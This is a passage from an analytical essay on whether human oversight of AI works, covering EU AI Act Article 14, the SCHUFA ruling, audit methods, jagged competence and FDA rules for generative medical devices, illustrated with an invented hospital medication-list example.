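A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A supplier that updates its model often would probably lose this exemption sooner than one that leaves it alone, but there could be disputes about which updates are significant. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for products such as medical devices where other EU laws protect people at least as well, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

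Providers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendment makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

### When a person's involvement counts as real

Data-protection law has addressed a similar problem for longer. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as courts have applied it, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organisations therefore have a reason to say that a person made the decision.

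The leading judgment is a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's automated score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without adequate protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

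The judgment sets no minimum amount of human work. It also concerned two separate companies, so a court might treat a hospital and its own pharmacist differently. Still, the judgment makes it risky to assume that an automated decision counts as a human one because a person signed it at the end.

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS gives a practical test rather than a legal interpretation. Human involvement is meaningful if it improves the quality of the decisions. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

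An external audit of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence in Spain, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate could reflect either careless or careful approval. At the hospital, a pharmacist who corrected every harmful list and left every good one alone would still approve 98% of the drafts. To tell whether reviewers are being careful, an auditor has to look at cases where the system was wrong.

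Overseers can fail to prevent unfair decisions even when they use their own judgement. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a fair AI than from an unfair one, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An organisation that wants its overseers to protect applicants has to make that part of their job and accept their decisions to override the AI.

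### Testing compliance with a checklist or an experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight meets Article 14. An auditor can work through a checklist that covers, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs. The table shows both methods applied to the hospital.

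| What Article 14 expects of the overseer | What a checklist records | What an experiment measures |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the system and notices malfunctions | The pharmacist completed a course on the model | How soon pharmacists report a simulated fault that removes blood thinners |
| Stays aware of automation bias | The course covered it | Whether pharmacists miss more drugs when reviewing drafts than when writing lists themselves |
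| Interprets the output correctly | A user guide exists | Whether pharmacists can tell a drug the model stopped from one it forgot |
| Can override it | The screen has a reject button | The share of seeded errors that are gone from the released lists |
| Can stop it safely | There is a stop button | How long a drill takes, and whether patients still get safe lists |

A checklist is cheap and easy to repeat. If an audit takes one person two days, it costs the hospital $960 at $60 an hour. It can also reveal some serious failures without an experiment, such as a night shift when nobody has the authority to reject a list.

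The likely abuse is that organisations collect documents instead of improving their oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that when companies are asked for evidence of human oversight, they often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Langer and colleagues write that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

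An experiment is better evidence because it measures what overseers do. Running the hospital's seeded-error test four times a year would take as much pharmacist time as two extra days of ordinary review, not counting the work of building the cases. For an organisation this large, the work involved is a weak reason not to run the test.

A small clinic that produced 20 lists a day and seeded errors at the same rate as the hospital would have one seeded error every ten days and need nearly three years to collect 100. It could pool its results with other clinics that use the same system, but it would then learn little about its own staff. Langer and colleagues also point out that experiments need people trained in research methods, and that organisations may have to repeat them when the system or the staff change. Some duties have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example,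 has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once.

Organisations can abuse experiments too, by planting obvious errors, warning the staff, testing only their best reviewers, or repeating the test until they like the result. If the hospital's true detection rate were 60%, and it ran four tests with 100 errors each and reported only the best, it would claim about 65% on average. An outsider should therefore choose the errors, and the hospital should commit in advance to reporting every result.

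Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator can see whether a company has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether that person is able to overrule the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, concludes that a provider can prove this ability only by promising to pay if the work fails. That is too pessimistic, since a well-run seeded-error test shows much of this ability. But Bauer is right that paperwork is weak evidence. The paper cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help, a problem that training certificates would not have revealed.

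Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But the hospital's arrangement could clearly pass the checklist while 8 harmful lists a day reached patients. It makes more sense to use the checklist to rule out arrangements that can't work, then test the rest by experiment.

Even a good experiment leaves it partly unclear whether the hospital meets its legal duty, because Article 14 doesn't say what detection rate counts as effective. Standards bodies are still working on the details, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about that work. Until there is a legal standard, the hospital could use its existing patient safety standard, which is that reviewed lists should be at least as good as those pharmacists write themselves.

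### How oversight rules can do harm

Some critics doubt that rules requiring human oversight help at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of someone catching mistakes lets governments justify using algorithms they should have rejected. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal.

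The hospital example shows why the second objection matters. Suppose the model produced 200 harmful lists a day instead of 20. If pharmacists caught 60% of them, the hospital would still send out 80 a day, yet it would satisfy any rule that only required a person to review each list. The AI Act is less vulnerable to this problem because it also requires accuracy and risk management. The EDPS shares much of Green's concern, and argues that regulators should ban systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on reviewers to correct them. Review can also come too late. If software picks out the wrong person for arrest, an officer who later corrects the mistake can't undo the arrest.

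The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a different objection, describing the human operator of an automated system as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the system's reputation. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was distracted, so the blame was not entirely misplaced, but the conviction did not address Uber's decision to remove two other safeguards.

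The hospital's pharmacists are in a similar position. If 13 pharmacists together miss 8 harmful lists a day, each signs about 135 of them over a year of 220 working days. After any serious injury, the hospital could discipline the pharmacist who signed the list, although a colleague would probably have missed as many.

### What a named person can offer

There is still a good reason to require a named person with the power to overrule an AI. If a welfare system stops a family's payments because its income records are wrong, the family needs someone who can look at new evidence, change the decision and explain it. Otherwise the welfare office can blame the software, and the software's supplier can say the office made the decision. A court can also question a named official about the decision.

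Much of Green's evidence doesn't undermine this protection, because the family points out the error and the reviewer doesn't have to spot a rare mistake unaided. The protection can also withstand Elish's objection if the organisation remains liable for errors that a careful reviewer would probably miss, and if someone other than the original reviewer hears the appeal.

Appeals protect only people who realise that something is wrong, and a patient can't easily notice that a drug is missing if they have never heard of it. Suppose patients question 300 of the hospital's lists in a year, and pharmacists change 150 of them, including 100 that contained a harmful error. Half of the appeals would have succeeded, but they would have corrected only about 3% of the roughly 2,900 harmful lists that get past the first review each year.

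A regulator could test whether a rule works by introducing it in randomly chosen welfare offices a year before the others. Independent experts would judge a sample of decisions from both groups, including ones that nobody had appealed. The rule would be protecting people if fewer wrong decisions stood in the offices that had it, more of the people with wrong decisions got them corrected, and the corrections came before people lost their homes. Counting appeals or overrides would not be enough, because both can rise without decisions improving.

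The same trial could test both objections. If offices with the rule kept faulty systems in use longer than the others, that would support Green's objection. To test Elish's, the regulator would need to track what happened after each serious error. An office that disciplined the reviewer every time but never changed the software or the workload would be using the reviewer as a crumple zone.

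## Overseeing one system that works in many fields

So far, the hospital's model has done one job. Because it is general-purpose, the hospital could also have it answer patients' messages, summarise scan results or draft letters to insurers, just by writing new instructions. But a pharmacist who is good at checking medication lists may be unable to check a scan summary, and the 60% detection rate for lists doesn't apply to other work.

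### An argument from policing

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review protects people much less when the AI is general-purpose. They take their examples from policing, where the best-known early systems were narrow tools that matched faces or estimated whether someone would reoffend.

To build a face-matching tool, developers have to define the task, collect photos with known answers and measure how often the tool is wrong. They can also measure whether it makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others. An officer who receives a match adds information the tool lacks, such as that the suspect was in prison on the day of the crime, and doesn't need to check how the tool calculated the match.

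A general-purpose model that summarises a case file does analysis that a police officer would otherwise do. Many different summaries could be acceptable, so there is no agreed standard for calculating an error rate. To notice that a summary is misleading, the officer has to know the right analysis already, in which case the model wasn't needed, or work it out from the file, which means redoing the job. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't get both the full time saving and the full protection of human judgement from the same piece of work.

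They also argue that the difficulty of building narrow AI tools used to limit their number. Each tool needed data and specialists, so regulators and researchers had some chance of keeping up. But someone can put a general-purpose model to a new use in the time it takes to write an instruction.

Many policies require stricter review only when the stakes are high. Relins and Birks argue that the stakes depend on who uses an output later. A summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about a child's safety. Suppose a police force produces 10,000 such summaries a year, 2% of them leave out something important, and supervisors later use 100 of them for such decisions. About two of those decisions will rest on a faulty summary, and the officers who approved the summaries couldn't have known which two.

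Relins and Birks suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes. It would take less work to check summaries only when they are used for serious decisions. The force could label every AI-written summary, link it to the original report, and require anyone making a serious decision to read the original. That means 100 careful checks a year instead of 10,000. However, the label has to stay with the text when someone copies it into another document. The rule also fails if the summary leaves out the warning sign that would have prompted a decision, because then nobody opens the original.

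### When checking takes less work than redoing

Checking a model's work requires redoing it for some tasks but not for others. Suppose a detective asks a model to find contradictions in 3,000 pages of witness statements, and it returns two conflicting passages with page numbers. Reading everything would take 100 hours at two minutes a page, but the detective can confirm the contradiction in a few minutes by reading the two passages. If the model reports no contradictions, the detective has no passages to check and would have to read all the statements to confirm the result.

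Checking a random sample of a system's work is sometimes enough. Suppose a police force has a model sort 20,000 old burglary reports by how the burglar got in, so that the force can decide where to offer people better locks. Officers check 400 reports at random and find 12 in the wrong category. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. That is accurate enough for planning, and officers had to read only 2% of the reports. Sampling would not be enough if each result could lead to someone's arrest.

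A partial check can also be worthwhile. At the invented hospital, reviewing a draft takes four minutes less than writing a list by hand, which saves 67 hours of work a day. Slightly fewer harmful lists go out, even though the review misses many errors. A check aimed at the worst errors can be even quicker. If comparing the blood thinners on a list with the patient's prescriptions takes one minute, the hospital could do this for every patient with about 17 hours of work a day.

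The argument is strongest for long summaries, which don't show what they leave out. Suppose an officer needs ten hours to read a 300-page file on a violent household and one more to write a summary. If a model writes the summary, the officer still has to read the file, even with an AI critic's help, to be sure that nothing important is missing, such as an old report that the suspect had strangled a partner. The model saves at most one of the 11 hours.

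Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish facts from judgement. A reviewer can compare a cited fact with its source, but has no source for checking how a model weighs conflicting facts. They propose recording this reasoning in a separate document, with its claims, evidence and limits, so that an expert can approve it once and other people can reuse it. For example, a kidney specialist could approve a rule for reducing doses, and pharmacists would only need to check that each list follows it. Review would then take less work where the rule determines the answer. The approach would help less with a summary, because a model can write a sensible rule about what to include and then not follow it.

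### Strong at one task and weak at the next

A model's weak points are often hard to predict, which makes it difficult for an organisation to focus its review on them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) uses the term "jagged competence" for strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the work of consultants who used it scored 40% higher on average than the work of those who didn't. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were right 19 percentage points less often, yet the quality of their recommendations went up, so a reviewer who judged the work by how well it read would have been misled.

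Newer models might well handle the task GPT-4 failed, but they have weak points too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* compares AI and human scores on several benchmarks and finds AI ahead of experts on difficult diagnoses and graduate-level science, but far behind people on household tasks for robots. Many of the scores come from models released between 2023 and 2025, so the pattern is more useful than the exact numbers.

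*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use if people can't tell where it is unreliable. Small changes in wording or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. At the hospital, suppose that 15 of the day's 20 harmful lists belong to 50 transplant patients and the other five are spread among 950 patients. The model then gets 30% of the transplant lists wrong and about 0.5% of the rest. If the hospital knew this, pharmacists could write those 50 lists by hand in a little over eight hours. With only the average of 2% to go on, they would have to spend 100 hours reviewing every list, and would still miss some of the 15.

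### Trust that spreads from one task to another

People usually learn what a model can do by trying it on a few tasks and guessing about the others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes followed patterns that software could predict.

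People often guess what an AI system can do in the same way they guess what another person can do. Someone who can answer college physics questions, for example, can probably do elementary maths too. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that correctly answers every question about arithmetic and multivariable calculus but none about single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. A person who saw it succeed at multivariable calculus would reasonably trust it with single-variable calculus. If that person gave it 100 questions on each of the three subjects, it would get 100 of the 300 wrong. A weaker model that could only do arithmetic would make no mistakes if its user knew its limits and asked it only arithmetic questions.

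The researchers found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a short interaction made people overconfident in them. Those models are now out of date, but people still seem to judge AI in the same way. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes abundant evidence that people in professional settings overestimate what AI can do, often after limited experience. It also cites experiments in which people trusted algorithms too little, particularly after seeing them make predictions or when a task seemed to need human judgement.

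One reason may be that people expect an AI to think like a person. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, people predicted what GPT-4o would choose when it made decisions on someone's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much AI would help even with simple tasks that take less than five minutes.

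These experiments didn't involve professionals reviewing real cases, so they can't show how far a pharmacist's trust would spread. But after a year of good medication lists, a pharmacist might accept the model's advice on whether a herbal remedy is safe with a cancer drug, even though nobody has tested it on that question. The hospital could label each output with the model's measured error rate for that type of task, or with "untested" if there is none. The label wouldn't show whether a particular answer was wrong, but it would make it harder to mistake success at one task for evidence about another.

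### Answers that need more than one expert

One model can cover more subjects than any reviewer, which makes it harder to route each output to the right expert. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, noted in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that a single model may be able to work across several clinical disciplines. The same model could identify tumour tissue on a biopsy image and run a chatbot that discusses the result with the patient. Checking the image analysis requires a pathologist, but checking the chatbot requires both a pathologist and someone who knows how patients misunderstand bad news.

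A reviewer from outside the field may add little. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, non-experts would have done better by always accepting the model's first answer.

It is also unclear whose performance a general-purpose model should match. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering comparing such products with a typical clinician or a panel, but hasn't settled whether to use generalists or specialists. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions about heart disease correctly, while family doctors answer 80% correctly and heart specialists 92%. The model would be an improvement in a village with only a family doctor, but would give worse answers than the specialist in a hospital that has one.

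Some answers combine several fields. A pregnant patient with epilepsy and a kidney transplant needs a medication list that suits all three conditions. A neurologist, an obstetrician and a transplant doctor could each approve the drugs they know without anyone noticing that the epilepsy drug weakens the one that protects the kidney. If the model gets each of the three parts right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time, and that figure leaves out errors caused by interactions between the parts. The hospital therefore needs to make one person, such as a senior pharmacist, responsible for checking that the parts fit together.

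Weakness in one skill can also cause failures in another. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* describes a small neural network trained to predict a sequence of boards, each filled with numbers. Good predictions depended on both a sum calculated from the current board and information from earlier boards. The network learned some sums better than others, which explained part of its uneven performance at prediction. The researchers could find this out because they had designed the task and knew which sums it needed. With a large model, people rarely know which intermediate steps an answer depends on. A test of the model's advice on pregnancy might therefore miss a failure that begins with a mistake in calculating kidney function.

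### What updates do to earlier tests

An update to a model can change how it behaves in all these fields at once. A new version often resembles the old one, and testers know from earlier tests where to look for problems, so Relins and Birks go a little too far when they argue that we can learn nothing about later versions from permission to use an earlier one. But the Norwegian breast-screening data showed that an update can improve a system overall while making it worse at recognising some cancers. A general-purpose model could get better at medication lists and worse at translating them, and a hospital that retested only the lists would miss the decline in translation.

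The hospital might not know about an update, because another company may control the model inside the product it buys. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how device makers can detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. The law firm Katten adds that makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that performance can also drift when nobody has changed the software. For example, the hospital might start admitting patients from a new specialist clinic whose drugs the model handles badly.

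The hospital's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce updates in advance and keep the old version running until the hospital has tested the new one.

### What it costs to test each use

Suppose the hospital finds 40 types of task for its model and wants to test each with 300 cases. Experts must make 12,000 judgements. At six minutes each, that takes 1,200 hours and costs $72,000 at $60 an hour. If the supplier releases three major updates in the first year, the hospital has to test the model once at the start and again after each update, which brings the total to $288,000.

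This estimate is probably low, since specialists cost more than $60 an hour and some outputs take far longer than six minutes to judge. If a long summary takes an hour to compare with the patient's record, 300 of them take 300 hours, a quarter of the time estimated for all 40 tasks. Two experts would also have to judge at least some of the cases independently, to show whether they agree on a standard.

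Even all this work gives only limited assurance. By the rule of three, 300 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%. With 40 tests, some tasks will also look better than they are. If the model's true error rate were 1% on every task, it would have about a 5% chance of getting all 300 cases right on each one, so on average two of the 40 tasks would show no errors by luck. A good overall result can also hide a weakness within a task. If only 15 of the 300 patients have had a transplant and the model makes no mistakes with them, its error rate for transplant patients could still be as high as about 18%.

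The hospital can reduce this work by running the same cases again after an update and asking experts to judge only the outputs that have changed. If one output in five has changed, they need to make 2,400 judgements instead of 12,000. Ordinary software can compare the drugs and doses in medication lists, but a person has to decide whether new wording in a summary has changed its meaning. The hospital should also not share the test cases with the supplier, because a model trained on them would do better in the test than in practice.

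Forty hospitals that use the same product could each test one task and share the results, so that scarce experts wouldn't have to repeat the same 12,000 judgements at every hospital. Relins and Birks doubt that findings about general-purpose models transfer well between settings, so each hospital would still need to check the most dangerous tasks on a small sample of its own patients.

Developers could also pay for the testing. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their products' safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate these products. Developers do know more about the model, but they know less about the hospital's patients and have a reason to choose easy test cases,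 so outsiders should have a say in the test.

### Five remedies compared

An organisation that can't test everything has several other options, and most of them work better in combination.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the permitted tasks | Keeps the model away from work that nobody has tested | A permitted task can turn into a different one, as when a patient's question about a bill mentions chest pain |
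| Send outputs to matching experts | Puts each output before someone able to recognise an error | Experts are scarce, and each may miss a conflict with another field |
| Prefer narrow tools | Gives a defined task and an error rate that people can measure | Many tasks have no suitable tool, and accuracy may fall in a new hospital |
| Test each use separately | Shows how the model does at the actual task | Costs a lot, and has to be repeated after major updates |
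| Pause deployment | Prevents harm from the model while evidence is missing | People lose any benefit, and errors in the existing service continue |

Relins and Birks recommend three measures in addition to a clear distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI. Police forces should use a narrow tool if they can build or obtain a suitable one. They should pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there are ways to evaluate it for specific policing tasks and enough evidence to judge how it behaves. An independent body should gather that evidence, decide which uses to allow, and require new tests when models change. This body would address the cost problem because it could test a use once on behalf of every force. Relins and Birks acknowledge that no country has a body with all the powers they describe.

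The preference for narrow tools is sensible, but a narrow tool may not have been well tested. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* (Litsou, Tzotzis and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI for ear, nose and throat medicine, most of it built for specific tasks such as finding sinus disease on scans. Most of the studies used existing data, and many systems were substantially less accurate when researchers tried them on patients from elsewhere. A hospital that buys a narrow tool still has to check that the published error rate holds for its own patients, but it has to check only one task, and that task usually has a right answer.

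The invented hospital should start with a short list of permitted tasks and block everything else. It would add a task after the system passed a test on it, and would name the people qualified to review the output. It should hold off on tasks that can do serious harm and that nobody can test properly, such as summarising a long record for a surgeon who won't read the original. Staff will be tempted to use public chatbots for blocked tasks, so they also need a quick way to propose additions to the list.

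### How the FDA treats general-purpose models

The FDA regulates a product according to its intended use. It said in 2024 that companies generally don't intend the large models underlying these products to be medical devices. But a diagnostic product built on such a model may be a device. Covington reports that the manufacturer would then have to evaluate the finished product, not just the model inside it.

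According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but as of September 2026 none used generative AI, which produces new text or images. The FDA doesn't regulate commercial chatbots, even when people ask them about their health. A lawyer told the outlet that most generative AI tools avoid FDA regulation by sticking to features such as administrative help. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model therefore can't assume that a regulator has tested it for that use.

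A company can get clearance for a narrow product built on a general-purpose model. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports that the FDA cleared software that detects and locates abnormalities such as lung nodules on chest X-rays. Its developers derived it from a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Relins and Birks would classify a product by its underlying model, even if the product has a narrow use, though their concern is with language models that produce open-ended text. The FDA's approach makes more sense for a task like finding lung nodules, because researchers can measure how many the software misses regardless of what else the underlying model could do. Relins and Birks's concern applies more strongly to a product that writes free-form reports.

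In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, creates no new rules. The main proposal is to assess these devices somewhat the way doctors are assessed. A device would first take the equivalent of an exam, to test such things as its clinical knowledge and whether it recognises dangerous situations and alerts a person. Its maker would then confirm its performance in a clinical setting, for example through shadow deployment, in which the device works on real cases but nobody acts on its output.

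The amount of testing could depend on how independently a product acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Products that only provide information would need the least testing, and those that treat patients without supervision would need the most. These criteria are better than whether a product is "AI". But this approach has the problem that Relins and Birks describe, because information that seems harmless when a product provides it may later determine a patient's treatment.

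The comparison with doctors has a weakness too. An exam can test only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but it works because people who can handle hard problems can usually handle easier ones too. A doctor who can manage a rare heart condition can almost certainly calculate a child's dose of paracetamol. A model with jagged competence might get the harder question right and the easier one wrong, so its exam would have to include many more ordinary cases.

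Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring would protect patients only if someone did it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well over time but don't always do so.

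The FDA may take years to turn these ideas into formal guidance. It has received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI* (2026), an article from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Britain is also revising its approach. In October, the government accepted every recommendation from a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Bone (2026), *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*.

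### What it costs to refuse a better system

Keeping an AI out of use can also harm people if the AI is more accurate than those it would help or replace. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. The Chamber represents companies that make these products, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but that interest doesn't invalidate the warning. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone outscored doctors who worked without it.

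Suppose a new general-purpose model would send out 2 harmful medication lists a day at the hospital, and pharmacists working by hand would send out 9. Refusing to use the model would expose seven more patients a day to a harmful list, or about 2,555 a year. If one harmful list in 200 leads to a death, the refusal would cause about 13 more deaths a year. Nobody would investigate those deaths as failures of AI policy, because they would seem to result from the ordinary mistakes of a busy hospital.

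The hospital can make this calculation only if it knows the model's error rate. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is as good as it seems, and a 20% chance that a hidden fault would give patients 50 harmful lists a day. If staff would take 30 days to notice the fault, using the model immediately risks 41 extra harmful lists a day for a month, or 1,230 in total, which a 20% chance reduces to an expected 246. Waiting would lead to an expected 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 extra harmful lists a day, because the model is probably better than the pharmacists. A pause to test the model is therefore worthwhile if it would reveal the fault and lasts less than about 44 days. A year's pause would lead to about 2,000 extra harmful lists in expectation, far more than it would prevent.

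The test for this task could be short. The model could draft 300 lists while pharmacists continued to write the real ones, and experts could judge the drafts in about 30 hours. A model with the hidden fault would produce around 15 harmful lists, while a good one would usually produce none or one.

Relins and Birks reasonably reply that organisations find it hard to withdraw a system once staff depend on it and managers have promised savings. A fault might then continue for much longer than 30 days after someone noticed it, which would justify a longer pause. They would also end their pause on general-purpose AI once there was enough evidence. But a pause doesn't produce evidence by itself. A police force or hospital that stops using a model without paying anyone to test it will know no more about it after a year, and the people whom a better system would have protected will have gone without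 it.
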